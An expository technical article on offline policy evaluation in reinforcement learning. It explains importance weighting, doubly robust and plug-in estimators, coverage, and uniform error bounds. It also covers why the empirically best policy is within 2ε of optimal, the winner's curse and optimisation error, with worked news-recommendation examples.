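# Uniform error bounds in offline policy evaluation and the near-optimality of empirical risk minimisation

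## Estimating the value of policies from logged data

Offline policy evaluation estimates how well a decision rule would perform, using data that a different rule collected. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing actions to earn reward, but medical statisticians face much the same problem when they compare treatment rules using patient records. A live trial would measure the new rule's performance directly, but trials are slow and expensive and can do harm, whereas records of past decisions usually already exist.

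A news site, for example, features one article when a reader opens the front page, then sees whether the reader clicks. What the site knows about the reader is the *context* x, the featured article is the *action* a, and the *reward* r is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. This one-step problem is called a contextual bandit. A *policy* π assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every context, so π(a|x) is the probability of showing article a to a reader with context x. The *policy value* v(π) is the expected total reward from following π, which here is the probability that a visit ends in a click. The *logging policy* μ is the policy that chose the articles in the recorded data.

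In *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) used a log of over 33 million events from the Yahoo! front page. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010), on the same application, traces the difficulty of offline evaluation to the "partial-label" nature of the data, because the log records a reader's response to the article displayed but not how that reader would have responded to the others. A live test on part of the traffic avoids this problem, but it requires engineering work and exposes readers to an untried policy.

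### Reweighting the log

Suppose that half the readers are sports fans and half follow politics, and that the site has a match report and an election story. The logging policy shows everyone the match report with probability 0.8. Ten visits produce this log:

| Reader | Article shown | Probability under μ | Visits | Clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports fan | Match report | 0.8 | 4 | 2 |
| Sports fan | Election story | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
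| Politics follower | Match report | 0.8 | 4 | 1 |
| Politics follower | Election story | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |

A new policy π would show the match report to sports fans and the election story to politics followers. The overall click rate, 4 in 10, is a poor guide to its value, because μ mostly showed politics followers an article that π would never show them. *Inverse propensity weighting* (often "inverse propensity scoring", or IPS) corrects the proportions by weighting each of the n visits:

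v̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ [π(aᵢ|xᵢ) / μ(aᵢ|xᵢ)] · rᵢ

Visits where π would have shown the other article get weight 0. Each of the four sports fans who saw the match report gets weight 1/0.8 = 1.25, and the one politics follower who saw the election story gets weight 1/0.2 = 5. The estimate is (2 × 1.25 + 1 × 5)/10 = 0.75.

This estimate is correct on average because actions occur in the log with probability μ(a|x), and dividing by μ(a|x) in the weight cancels that probability, leaving the average reward under π. The method requires a record of the logging probabilities but no model of what readers like. However, a single click can change the estimate substantially. If that one politics follower had not clicked, the estimate would have been 0.25.

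One could instead fit a model r̂(x, a) of the expected reward and average its predictions for the actions that π would choose. This is the direct method, and a bad model biases it however long the log is. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, took an older idea from statistics and combined the two approaches. Their *doubly robust* estimator starts from the model's prediction and adds a reweighted correction for the errors that the log reveals:

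v̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ { Σₐ π(a|xᵢ) r̂(xᵢ, a) + [π(aᵢ|xᵢ) / μ(aᵢ|xᵢ)] · (rᵢ − r̂(xᵢ, aᵢ)) }

The doubly robust estimator is unbiased if either the reward model or the logging probabilities are correct, and a decent model keeps the corrections small, so large weights add less variance. But Wang, Agarwal and Dudík (2016), in *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, proved that when contexts vary continuously and nothing guarantees a good reward model, no estimator can improve on either plain reweighting or the doubly robust estimator by more than a constant factor in the worst case. In their experiments, though, the doubly robust estimator easily beat plain reweighting.

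### Several decisions in a row

A reader who finishes one article may stay for another, and the first choice affects how attentive that reader is at the second. The usual model for this is a *finite-horizon Markov decision process*, here in the version of Yin, Bai and Wang (2020), in *Near-Optimal Provable Uniform Convergence in Offline Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*. An episode consists of H decisions, and H is the *horizon*. At step t the process is in one of S states, which take over the role of the context, and the policy picks one of A actions. A reward in [0,1] with mean rₜ(s, a) follows, and the next state is s′ with probability Pₜ(s′|s, a). These probabilities depend on the current step, state and action and on nothing earlier, which is what "Markov" means. If dₜ^π(s, a) denotes the probability that an episode under π is in state s with action a at step t, then

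v(π) = Σₜ Σₛ Σₐ dₜ^π(s, a) · rₜ(s, a),

a number between 0 and H.

Inverse propensity weighting extends to episodes of H steps, with each episode weighted by the product of its single-step ratios. Wang (2021) explains in the lecture slides *From OPE to Uniform OPE* that the variance of this product grows exponentially with H. For example, suppose each episode has ten steps with two articles to choose from at each step, the logging policy chooses uniformly at random, and the target policy is deterministic. On average, only one episode in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 agrees with the target policy at every step, and that episode gets a weight of 1,024. A log of a thousand episodes has a more than one-in-three chance of containing no such episode.

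The *model-based plug-in* estimator avoids the product. It estimates the process itself by counting:

P̂ₜ(s′|s, a) = (visits to s, a at step t that led to s′) / (visits to s, a at step t)

r̂ₜ(s, a) = average reward over the visits to s, a at step t

These numbers define an empirical model, and v̂(π) is the value of π in that model. Suppose sessions on the news site last two steps. Every reader arrives "new" and is either "engaged" or "restless" at the second step, and μ picks each article with probability one half. Twenty sessions give these counts:

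| Step | State | Article | Visits | Clicks | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New | Match report | 10 | 4 | 5 engaged, 5 restless |
| 1 | New | Election story | 10 | 3 | 9 engaged, 1 restless |
| 2 | Engaged | Match report | 8 | 6 | – |
| 2 | Engaged | Election story | 6 | 3 | – |
| 2 | Restless | Match report | 4 | 1 | – |
| 2 | Restless | Election story | 2 | 0 | – |

The policy that shows the election story first and the match report second has an estimated value of 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 1.0 clicks per session. Showing the match report twice gives 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.9. The first policy has the higher estimate, even though it opens with the less popular article, because it keeps more readers engaged.

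The rate of 0.75 for engaged readers comes from all eight who saw the match report at step 2, whichever article they saw first. Reweighting whole episodes would discard some of those eight. Pooling these readers is valid only if the Markov property holds and the log records the states. Importance weighting is still useful when either condition fails.

### Coverage

None of this helps with an action that the logging policy never took. *Coverage* is how often the logging policy visits the situations and takes the actions that a target policy would. For example, the choices in the ten-visit log could also include a science story that μ never showed. A candidate policy would give sports fans the match report and politics followers the science story. Only the sports fans contribute to its inverse propensity estimate, which is 2 × 1.25/10 = 0.25. If sports fans click on the match report half the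 time and politics followers click on the science story nine times in ten, the true value is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.7.

The missing 0.45 is the expected reward from the unlogged action. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) proved in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* that the bias always takes this form, and a longer log does not reduce it. The plug-in estimator of Yin and colleagues also omits this reward. Where a count is zero, it sets both the reward and the transition probabilities to zero, so in a multi-step problem the estimate also leaves out all rewards that would have followed the unlogged action.

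Whether the unlogged action looks bad or good depends on an arbitrary choice of how rewards are scored. Scoring a click as 0 and no click as −1 doesn't change which policy is best. But on the same ten visits, the candidate with the science story now gets −0.25, the same as the policy that shows politics followers the election story. The only politics follower shown that story in the log clicked it. Sachdeva and colleagues give a starker case, again with rewards between −1 and 0. A good policy has value −0.1 and a bad one −0.7, and the bad one puts 0.6 of its probability on actions that the log lacks. If each of those actions earns −1, the estimate omits 0.6 of the bad policy's loss, so both policies are estimated at −0.1, even with unlimited data.

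For multi-step problems, Yin and colleagues summarise coverage in a single number, d_m, which is the smallest non-zero probability with which the logging policy reaches any state-action pair at any step. Suppose the transition frequencies in the two-step table are the true probabilities. Then 30 per cent of readers are restless at step 2, the logging policy splits them evenly between the articles, and d_m = 0.15. The rarest pair appears n·d_m times on average in n episodes, or three times in twenty episodes here, and their error bounds have this product in the denominator. If the logging policy reaches all S·A pairs at some step, d_m cannot exceed 1/(SA), so it must be small in a large problem.

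The definition skips pairs with probability zero, so d_m can be large even if nobody ever saw a particular science story. A bound for all policies must therefore also assume that μ reaches every pair that some candidate policy would reach. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), an overview of the theory, contrasts this all-policy coverage with single-policy coverage, where the log need only cover one good policy. When a log lacks all-policy coverage, one remedy is pessimism, which ranks policies by a lower confidence bound on their value.

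### Pointwise and uniform bounds

Good coverage makes the estimate for any one policy settle down as the log grows. A *pointwise error bound* puts a number on this. For a policy π fixed before anyone sees the data,

|v̂(π) − v(π)| ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − δ,

where δ is a small chance of failure. The probability here runs over the logs that μ might have produced: all but a fraction δ of them give a good estimate of π. Another policy has its own set of misleading logs. Anyone who reads the log first and picks a policy afterwards can land on one for which this particular log is misleading, and the bound does not cover that case.

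The estimate can be badly wrong when the policy is chosen using the same log. Suppose the context is so detailed that no two visits are alike, μ picks between two articles with equal probability, and every reader clicks with probability 0.1 regardless of the article shown. Every policy then has value 0.1. Consider a policy that assigns each recorded reader who clicked the article they were shown, and each reader who did not click the other article. Every visit with a click gets weight 2 and every other visit gets weight 0, so the estimate is close to 0.2, twice the true value. More visits do not reduce this error, although the same estimator converges to 0.1 for any policy fixed beforehand.

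A milder form of the problem occurs with shorter lists of candidates. If each of a hundred policies has a bound that fails 5 per cent of the time, and the failures are independent, at least one bound fails with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4 per cent. Picking the highest estimate also favours policies whose estimates are too high.

A *uniform error bound* closes the gap by covering a whole class Π of policies at once:

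max over π in Π of |v̂(π) − v(π)| ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − δ

(with a supremum in place of the max if the class is infinite). When this bound holds, a single log gives accurate estimates for every policy in Π, however the policy was chosen. Yin and colleagues pursue uniform bounds because a policy produced by a learning algorithm depends on the data. A uniform bound requires more data than a bound for one fixed policy. It also limits how rich Π can be, since a class that contains every lookup table of past clicks has no useful uniform bound in the example above.

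### Empirical risk minimisation

The distinction predates offline evaluation. Bernoulli's theorem shows that the frequency of a single event in repeated trials converges to its probability. In *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971) asked when the frequencies of a whole class of events, all measured on the same sample, converge uniformly to their probabilities. This can fail for the class of open sets. If points are drawn uniformly from the interval from 0 to 1, any finite sample is contained in some open set of almost no length, so that set has frequency 1 and probability close to 0.

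Their sufficient condition rests on the *growth function* m(r), the largest number of different subsets that events in the class can pick out of r points. Either m(r) = 2ʳ for every r, or a polynomial in r bounds it. For a sample of size ℓ ≥ 2/ε² they proved that

P(largest deviation > ε) ≤ 4 · m(2ℓ) · e^(−ε²ℓ/8),

and when m is polynomial the exponential factor wins. For half-lines of the form x ≤ a, where m(r) = r + 1, the formula gives 12,000 draws as enough to hold every frequency within 0.1 of its probability, with about 97 per cent confidence.

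Vapnik and Chervonenkis had these results in draft in July 1966 and announced them in 1968. Bottou (2013) points out in *In hindsight* that the three-page announcement already described a uniform law of large numbers as "necessary in the construction of learning algorithms". Those algorithms were for supervised learning, where each training example comes with the correct answer. In *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, Vapnik defines the *risk* of a prediction function as its expected loss on new examples and the *empirical risk* as its average loss on the training set. *Empirical risk minimisation* picks the function with the lowest empirical risk from a given class. According to Vapnik, the risk of that function approaches the lowest in the class if and only if empirical risk converges to risk uniformly over the class.

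Empirical risk minimisation extends to logged decisions by replacing prediction functions with policies and loss with negative reward. It then chooses the policy in Π with the highest estimated value, called the *empirically best policy*. In the two-step news example, this is the policy with an estimate of 1.0. With the plug-in estimator, standard planning methods can find this policy by solving the empirical model.

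Unlike a labelled example in supervised learning, which determines the loss of every possible prediction, a log entry gives the reward of only one action. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015) warn in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* that the variance of the estimates can therefore differ vastly between policies. It is low for policies close to μ and high for those that favour rarely logged actions. A uniform bound has to cover the high-variance estimates too. If the estimate for every policy in Π is within ε of its true value, the policy with the highest estimate is at most 2ε worse than the best policy in Π.

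## How a uniform error bound makes the empirically best policy near-optimal

This guarantee has a short proof. Let π* be the policy in Π with the highest true value, and let π̂ be the empirically best policy. The *suboptimality* of π̂ is v(π*) − v(π̂), the expected reward that a site gives up by following π̂ instead of π*. Nobody knows either value, but adding and subtracting the two estimates splits the difference into three terms:

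v(π*) − v(π̂) = [v(π*) − v̂(π*)] + [v̂(π*) − v̂(π̂)] + [v̂(π̂) − v(π̂)]

The first term is the error on the best policy, which is at most ε under the uniform bound. The second is the gap between the two estimates. It is never positive, because π̂ has the highest estimate in the class and π* belongs to the class too. (If a search finds only an approximate maximum, this term can be positive, and the shortfall adds to the loss.) The third term is the error on the chosen policy, again at most ε. Therefore

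v(π*) − v(π̂) ≤ ε + 0 + ε = 2ε.

The argument is standard in supervised learning. *Introduction to Statistical Learning Theory*, by Bousquet, Boucheron and Lugosi, uses it for the prediction rule with the lowest empirical risk. Yin and colleagues extended it to offline policy evaluation. *Optimal Uniform OPE and Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yin and Wang, 2021) applies it separately to the expected reward from each starting state and first action. This works because planning in the empirical model yields one policy that is best in that model from every starting state. If the estimates are within ε of the true values for each starting state and action, the guarantee holds for each kind of reader, not only for the average reader.

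The derivation involves no probability. It applies to any log on which every estimate is within ε of the true value, whether the estimates come from reweighting, a plug-in model or another method. So if the uniform bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ, the 2ε guarantee does too. A pointwise bound would cover the first term but not the third, because π̂ depends on the log. Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Policy learning "without" overlap*, consider the third term the hardest to control, since π̂ may have been chosen only because its estimate was much too high.

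By the same reasoning, any policy whose estimate is more than 2ε below the highest estimate has a lower true value than π̂ and can be ruled out. In the two-step news example, opening with the election story had an estimate of 1.0 clicks per session and showing the match report twice had 0.9. The estimates differ by 0.1, so the site could discard the second policy if ε were 0.04 but not if it were 0.06.

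### The factor of two

A loss close to 2ε requires errors in opposite directions. Take two policies and ε = 0.10:

| Policy | True value | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| B | 0.61 | 0.71 | +0.10 |

Both estimates are within 0.10 of the truth. B has the higher estimate, so empirical risk minimisation picks B and loses 0.80 − 0.61 = 0.19. Lowering B's true value and its estimate together, towards 0.60 and 0.70, brings the loss arbitrarily close to 0.20, or 2ε, so no smaller multiple of ε is a valid bound.

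No other selection rule that uses only the estimates and ε has a better guarantee. Suppose both policies have an estimate of 0.70. Either one could be worth 0.80 and the other 0.60, and the estimates don't show which. Whichever policy the rule picks, it loses 0.20 in one of these two cases. Tossing a coin reduces the expected loss to 0.10, but this advantage shrinks as the class grows. If K policies all have an estimate of 0.70, and one is worth 0.80 and the rest 0.60, a random choice picks the best one with probability 1/K and has an expected loss of 0.20 × (1 − 1/K).

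Jin and colleagues describe how a log can in practice lead to choosing the worse policy. The logging policy often takes the actions of the better policy and seldom those of the worse one. The estimate for the better policy is then accurate, but the estimate for the worse policy varies so much from log to log that it has a considerable chance of being higher. But the loss can hardly exceed ε in this case, because only one of the two errors is large.

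### Where 2ε overstates the loss

Keeping track of signs gives a sharper inequality:

v(π*) − v(π̂) ≤ [v(π*) − v̂(π*)] + max over π in Π of [v̂(π) − v(π)]

An estimate that is too high for π* or too low for some other policy does no harm. Bach (2020), in *Learning theory from first principles*, derives a version with a separate one-sided maximum for each direction of error, then mentions the looser form with twice the largest absolute error. The first term needs only a one-sided pointwise bound, which is weaker than the maximum in Bach's version. This is because the best policy depends on the readers and not on the log, so π* counts as a policy fixed in advance, although nobody knows which one it is. If the pointwise bound is 0.03 and the uniform bound is 0.10, the loss is at most 0.13 instead of 0.20. The probability that either bound fails is at most the sum of their failure probabilities.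 Jin and colleagues also give each policy its own error bound, so one badly covered policy need not weaken the guarantee for the rest.

The gap between the 2ε bound and the actual loss is larger when the policies share an error. Suppose the log comes from a holiday week in which readers clicked much less than usual, and every estimate is 0.30 too low. Policy A from the table has an estimate of 0.50 and policy B has 0.31. The uniform error is 0.30, so the bound is 0.60, but empirical risk minimisation still picks A and the actual loss is zero.

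What matters for the choice is the error in the *differences* between policies. Suppose that for every pair π and π′ the estimated difference v̂(π) − v̂(π′) is within η of the true difference v(π) − v(π′). Then

v(π*) − v(π̂) ≤ v̂(π*) − v̂(π̂) + η ≤ η.

Two errors of at most ε can shift a difference by at most 2ε, so η never has to be larger than 2ε. In the table, η equals 2ε, where the true difference between A and B is 0.19, the estimated difference is −0.01, and the error is 0.20. In the holiday week, η is zero.

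Random errors also partly cancel. With inverse propensity weighting, a visit on which two policies would show the same article gets the same weight under both, so it drops out of the difference between their estimates. Consider a log of 10,000 visits in which μ picked between two articles with equal probability and one reader in ten clicked, whichever article they saw. The estimate for any one deterministic policy has a standard error of about 0.0044. For two policies that agree on 95 per cent of visits, the estimated difference has a standard error of 0.0014, compared with 0.0062 if their errors were independent. This cancellation is one reason finding a good policy can take less data than evaluating every policy accurately.

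In *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025) compare each policy with the logging policy μ. They estimate the improvement over μ as the average of (wᵢ − 1)·rᵢ, where wᵢ is the propensity weight. When a policy gives the logged action the same probability as μ did, wᵢ is 1 and the visit adds nothing to the estimate or its noise. They then look for the policy with the best prospect of a statistically significant improvement, measured by the expected ratio of the estimated improvement to its standard error. That policy stays close to μ and usually randomises. Moving from it towards the policy with the highest expected reward always lowers this ratio, and in somewhat pathological cases the reward-maximising policy becomes harder to confirm as the sample grows.

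### Errors that remain with unlimited data

The guarantee compares π̂ with the best policy in Π, and the best policy of all may lie outside the class. Call that policy π°. Then

v(π°) − v(π̂) ≤ [v(π°) − v(π*)] + 2ε,

and the term in brackets is the *approximation error*. Suppose sports fans click on the match report with probability 0.5 and on the election story with probability 0.1, while politics followers click on them with probabilities 0.2 and 0.6. With equal numbers of both groups, showing everyone the same article yields 0.35 clicks per visit, whichever article it is. Matching the article to the reader yields 0.55. If Π contains only the two policies that ignore the reader, the site falls 0.20 short even with perfect estimates.

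A larger class reduces the approximation error but makes a uniform bound harder to obtain. Bousquet and colleagues point out that one can bound the estimation error (here the 2ε part) without assumptions about the target, whereas the approximation error may shrink arbitrarily slowly as the class grows unless one assumes something about the best rule. But in multi-step problems with finitely many states and actions, some deterministic policy is always optimal, so the class of all deterministic policies has no approximation error.

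More data also don't remove bias in the estimates. One cause of bias is hidden confounding, where a factor missing from the log influenced both the action and the outcome. Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, mention road conditions that affect both whether a driver brakes and whether an accident follows. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all hazards occur on ice. Braking halves the risk of an accident, from 20 to 10 per cent on ice and from 2 to 1 per cent on a dry road. Drivers brake at 80 per cent of the hazards on ice but 10 per cent of those on dry roads.

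If the log omits the ice, accidents follow 9 per cent of the decisions to brake and 5.3 per cent of the decisions not to, so empirical risk minimisation picks never braking over always braking. But the true accident rates are 5.5 per cent for always braking and 11 per cent for never braking. The 2ε inequality still holds, but ε must be at least 5.7 percentage points, the error in the estimate for never braking, however long the log is.

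Liao and colleagues raise a similar concern in medicine. Doctors withdraw treatment from patients who move to comfort care, and a policy learned from records that omit this context may copy the withdrawal. Correcting for a hidden confounder requires extra information, such as an instrument (a variable that influences the action but affects the outcome only through it) or recorded proxies for the hidden factor. Hidden confounding does not arise on a news site that randomises its articles using only the recorded context.

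But randomised data do not protect against a wrong model. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example with a treatment dose t between 0 and 1. The true outcome rises linearly to its maximum near the top of the range, then falls steeply to 0 at t = 1. If the maximum is 1 and occurs at t = 0.98, an analyst with unlimited data on randomly assigned doses who fits a straight line through the origin gets a slope of 0.99. The line's mean squared error is below 0.007, so by the usual standards it is an excellent model. But it predicts the best outcome at t = 1, where the prediction is 0.99 and the true outcome is 0. The 2ε guarantee depends on the model's largest error over policies, which is 0.99 for policies that assign a single dose, even though the average error over the logged doses is tiny.

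### Why the winner's estimate tends to be too high

Maximisation creates a bias of its own, even if v̂(π) is unbiased for each fixed policy. On every log v̂(π̂) is at least v̂(π*), so averaging over logs gives

E[v̂(π̂)] ≥ E[v̂(π*)] = v(π*) ≥ E[v(π̂)].

The winner's estimate is thus, on average, at least as high as the value of the best policy in the class, and therefore at least as high as the value of π̂. This is called the *winner's curse*, a name associated with auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be someone who overestimated the prize. On a particular log, the winner's estimate may still be too low.

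The effect grows with the number of policies in close competition. If all the policies have the same true value, and their errors are independent and normally distributed with the same standard error, the winner's estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard errors with three policies, 1.54 with ten and 2.51 with a hundred. The effect weakens as the true values move apart, because random errors are then less likely to change which policy wins. With two policies, the average excess is 0.56 standard errors if their true values are equal, 0.21 if they are two standard errors apart and 0.01 if they are four apart. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, fixed an error in their earlier simulations and also found that the expected disappointment decreases as the true values of the alternatives move apart.

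A uniform bound limits this bias but does not remove it. The bound covers every policy in Π, including π̂, so v(π̂) lies between v̂(π̂) − ε and v̂(π̂) + ε. In the table, B's estimate of 0.71 puts its value between 0.61 and 0.81, and its true value is 0.61, the lower limit. The highest estimate is also within ε of v(π*). It is at least v(π*) − ε because the estimate for π* is at least that high, and it is at most v(π*) + ε because no policy in the class has a higher value than π*. A site can therefore learn the best achievable value to within ε, even though the policy it picks may be up to 2ε worse than π*.

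The interval is valid for any policy in Π, however it was produced. Yin and colleagues list several kinds of algorithm whose output could be evaluated this way, including methods that make only safe improvements to an existing policy and heuristics that reward curiosity or diversity. An analyst can try them all on the same log, adjust their settings and rerun them, and the same ε applies to every result. If v̂(π̂) − ε exceeds the value of the policy now in use, switching to π̂ is an improvement.

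Accurate estimates of the differences between policies are not enough to estimate the chosen policy's value. An error shared by all policies cancels when we compare them, but it remains in full in the estimate of each policy's value. In the holiday week, the site picked the right policy but would have expected 0.50 clicks per visit from it, when its true value was 0.80.

### Choosing among candidates on held-out data

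A common alternative is to split the log. The analyst trains K candidate policies on one part, perhaps with different algorithms or settings, and scores them on the other part, which contains m visits. The held-out visits played no role in training, so relative to them the candidates are fixed policies. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent bounded quantities strays from its expected value, then gives a uniform bound over the short list. With probability at least 1 − δ,

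|v̂(πₖ) − v(πₖ)| ≤ b · √(log(2K/δ) / (2m)) for all K candidates at once,

where rewards lie between 0 and 1 and b is the largest possible propensity weight.

The error grows only as the square root of log K. If μ chose between two articles with equal probability, b is 2. With 10,000 held-out visits and δ = 0.05, the bound is as follows:

| Candidates | Error bound ε | Largest loss relative to the best candidate, 2ε |
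|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.027 | – |
| 10 | 0.035 | 0.069 |
| 1,000 | 0.046 | 0.092 |
| 100,000 | 0.055 | 0.110 |

Increasing the number of candidates from ten to a hundred thousand raises the error by about 60 per cent. The last column comes from applying the 2ε argument to the short list instead of Π.

That column compares the winner with the best candidate on the list, which may be far worse than π*. If training produced ten poor policies, the winner is also poor. A uniform bound over all of Π gives a guarantee relative to π* and lets the analyst use the whole log for both training and evaluation, which Yin and colleagues count among its advantages. But its ε has to cover every policy in Π, so for a rich class it can be much larger than the figures in the table. A held-out score is then a more informative estimate of a particular policy's value.

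The highest of the K held-out scores also tends to be too high, a small-scale winner's curse that the bound already allows for. A single candidate chosen without looking at the held-out visits has an unbiased score. But if the analyst sees the scores, revises the candidates and scores them again on the same visits, the new candidates depend on those visits, and the calculation for K fixed policies no longer applies.

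Selection from a finite set of policies also depends on coverage. *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning* (2024) gives a selection rule whose guarantee requires the logged data to cover only the best candidate's actions. The bound on the loss is smaller when that candidate resembles the logging policy.

Splitting the data does not help if the scores come from a biased model. In the dosing example, two analysts with separate unlimited samples would fit the same line, so the second would confirm the first one's prediction of 0.99. A more flexible model may still be biased, because it needs regularisation, which deliberately limits how closely it fits the data. Bastani and colleagues prove that this bias can produce large false gains even if the model family contains the truth and the analyst splits the sample.

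Bastani and colleagues surveyed ten years of the journal *Management Science* and found 55 papers that estimated a model, optimised a decision with it and reported the improvement. All but two used model predictions to evaluate the result, and 35 used the same model that had produced the decision. To see how much this could matter, they simulated the assignment of refugees to cities in a setting where no policy could raise expected employment above that of random assignment. Model-based evaluation still showed gains of around 60 per cent, within the range of 22 to 75 per cent reported in published studies of refugee matching. The simulation does not prove that the published gains were false, and one of the research teams has since established gains without relying on a model's predictions.

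Held-out inverse propensity weighting avoids the problem when the logging probabilities are known, because it needs no reward model. With the doubly robust estimator, a poor reward model only widens the confidence interval. Both methods can have high variance when there are many actions, which is often why analysts used a model in the first place.

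## Separating optimisation error from statistical error

The 2ε guarantee assumes that the site finds the policy with the highest estimate. In a large class, a search may run out of time or get stuck before it gets there. Let π̃ be the policy that the site ends up with. Its *optimisation error* is the amount by which its estimate falls short of the highest estimate in the class:

ε_opt = v̂(π̂) − v̂(π̃)

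Putting π̃ in place of π̂ in the earlier three-term split gives

v(π*) − v(π̃) = [v(π*) − v̂(π*)] + [v̂(π*) − v̂(π̃)] + [v̂(π̃) − v(π̃)].

The first and third terms are still at most ε each, because both policies belong to Π. In the middle term, v̂(π*) cannot exceed v̂(π̂), so the difference is at most ε_opt. Therefore

v(π*) − v(π̃) ≤ 2ε + ε_opt.

The 2ε part is the statistical error, which better data can reduce, and ε_opt depends on the search. The bound holds however the site found π̃, even if an editor wrote it by hand or an algorithm produced it while maximising something other than v̂.

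Suppose ε = 0.10 and the search guarantees a policy within 0.03 of the highest estimate. The class contains two policies:

| Policy | True value | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| B | 0.58 | 0.68 | +0.10 |

A has the higher estimate, but B's estimate is only 0.02 lower, so the search may return B. The site then loses 0.80 − 0.58 = 0.22, which is just below the bound of 0.23. If the bound uses this gap of 0.02 instead of the search's tolerance, it is exactly 0.22.

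A perfect search would have picked A and lost nothing, so in this case a shortfall of 0.02 in the estimates led to a loss of 0.22 for the site. The worst-case loss rises by only 0.02, though, because even a perfect search can lose almost 0.20 when the errors are this large. If the highest estimate belongs to a badly overrated policy, an imperfect search that misses it may do no harm.

The sharper bound based on differences between policies extends in the same way. If every estimated difference is within η of the true one, the loss is at most η + ε_opt. In the holiday week, every estimate was 0.30 too low, so η was zero and only search error could have caused a loss.

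### When to stop optimising

More computation does not reduce ε, so it soon brings little benefit. With ε = 0.10, cutting ε_opt from 0.03 to 0.003 lowers the bound from 0.23 to 0.203, and no search can bring it below 0.20. If ε shrinks as 1/√n, a log four times as long would lower the bound to 0.13 with ε_opt still at 0.03.

This reasoning comes from supervised learning. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, point out that the empirical risk is only an approximation of the true risk, so it should not be necessary to minimise it with great accuracy. For a prediction rule with d parameters, n training examples and a tolerance ρ on the empirical risk, they bound the estimation and optimisation errors together by c(ρ + √(d/n)), where c is a constant. Once ρ is well below √(d/n), reducing it further hardly changes the sum. (Their ρ corresponds to ε_opt here. They use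 "optimisation error" for the resulting change in true risk.)

When computing time is short, it can even help to ignore part of the log. Suppose, for illustration, that ε = 10/√n, that ε_opt starts at 0.64 and halves with every pass through the data, and that the site has time to process 1.28 million visits in total, counting repeats.

| Visits used | Passes | 2ε | ε_opt | Bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
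| 80,000 | 16 | 0.071 | 0.00001 | 0.071 |
| 160,000 | 8 | 0.050 | 0.0025 | 0.053 |
| 320,000 | 4 | 0.035 | 0.040 | 0.075 |
| 640,000 | 2 | 0.025 | 0.160 | 0.185 |

Of these options, 160,000 visits give the best bound. With half as many, the search is almost perfect but the estimates are worse, and with four times as many, the search has barely started when time runs out. Bottou and Bousquet call a learning problem large-scale if the binding limit is computing time and small-scale if it is the number of examples.

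They also found that an algorithm that is good at optimisation is not necessarily good at learning. Ordinary gradient descent goes through the whole training set before each update, while stochastic gradient descent updates after every example and is much slower to reach a precise minimum. When the estimation error shrinks as 1/√n, halving the target error roughly quadruples the computing time for gradient descent but only doubles it for the stochastic version. The analysis assumes a convex loss, which has no local minima to get trapped in, so an optimiser can reach any tolerance given enough time.

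### Planning in an estimated model

For the plug-in estimator in multi-step problems, Theorem 4.1 of Yin and colleagues gives the decomposition with an explicit statistical term. In its first part, π̃ may depend on the data in any way, as long as its estimate is within ε_opt of the highest. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

v(π*) − v(π̃) ≤ c·√(H⁴·S·log(HSA/δ) / (n·d_m)) + ε_opt,

where n is the number of logged episodes and c is a constant. The second part tightens the statistical term when δ is smaller than e^(−S), and more so if π̃ is deterministic. The third part shrinks the statistical term of the first by a factor of √(HS):

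v(π*) − v(π̃) ≤ c·√(H³·log(HSA/δ) / (n·d_m)) + ε_opt

This stronger result has two extra conditions. First, ε_opt must be no larger than √H/S. Second, at every state and step, the estimated value of continuing with π̃ must be within ε_opt of that of continuing with π̂. The first part requires only the overall estimates to be close, and these are averages over the states an episode is likely to visit.

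The two-step news example shows the difference. The empirically best policy opens with the election story and then shows everyone the match report, for an estimated 1.0 clicks per session. A second policy differs only in showing restless readers the election story at step 2. In the log, a quarter of the restless readers who saw the match report clicked on it, and none clicked on the election story. One reader in ten is restless after the election story, so the second policy's overall estimate is lower by 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025. But its estimated value for a restless reader at step 2 is 0 instead of 0.25. The first part of the theorem therefore applies with ε_opt = 0.025, and the third only with ε_opt = 0.25.

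An analyst can check the stronger condition because it involves only estimates. Yin and colleagues consider the limit of √H/S mild because it grows with the horizon H, but it is still demanding when the number of states S is large. With 100 steps and 1,000 states, the limit is 0.01, on a scale where values can reach 100.

Agarwal, Kakade and Yang (2019), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal*, proved a similar guarantee in which ε_opt has a much larger coefficient. Their process has no fixed end. A reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times its face value, where the discount factor γ is below 1, so 1/(1−γ) plays the role of the horizon. The data come from a simulator that supplies N sampled next states for every state and action, which removes the coverage problem. Suppose π̃ is within ε_opt of the best policy in the empirical model from every state and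 first action. If N is large enough for a target accuracy e, then with high probability π̃ loses at most

e + 9·ε_opt/(1−γ)

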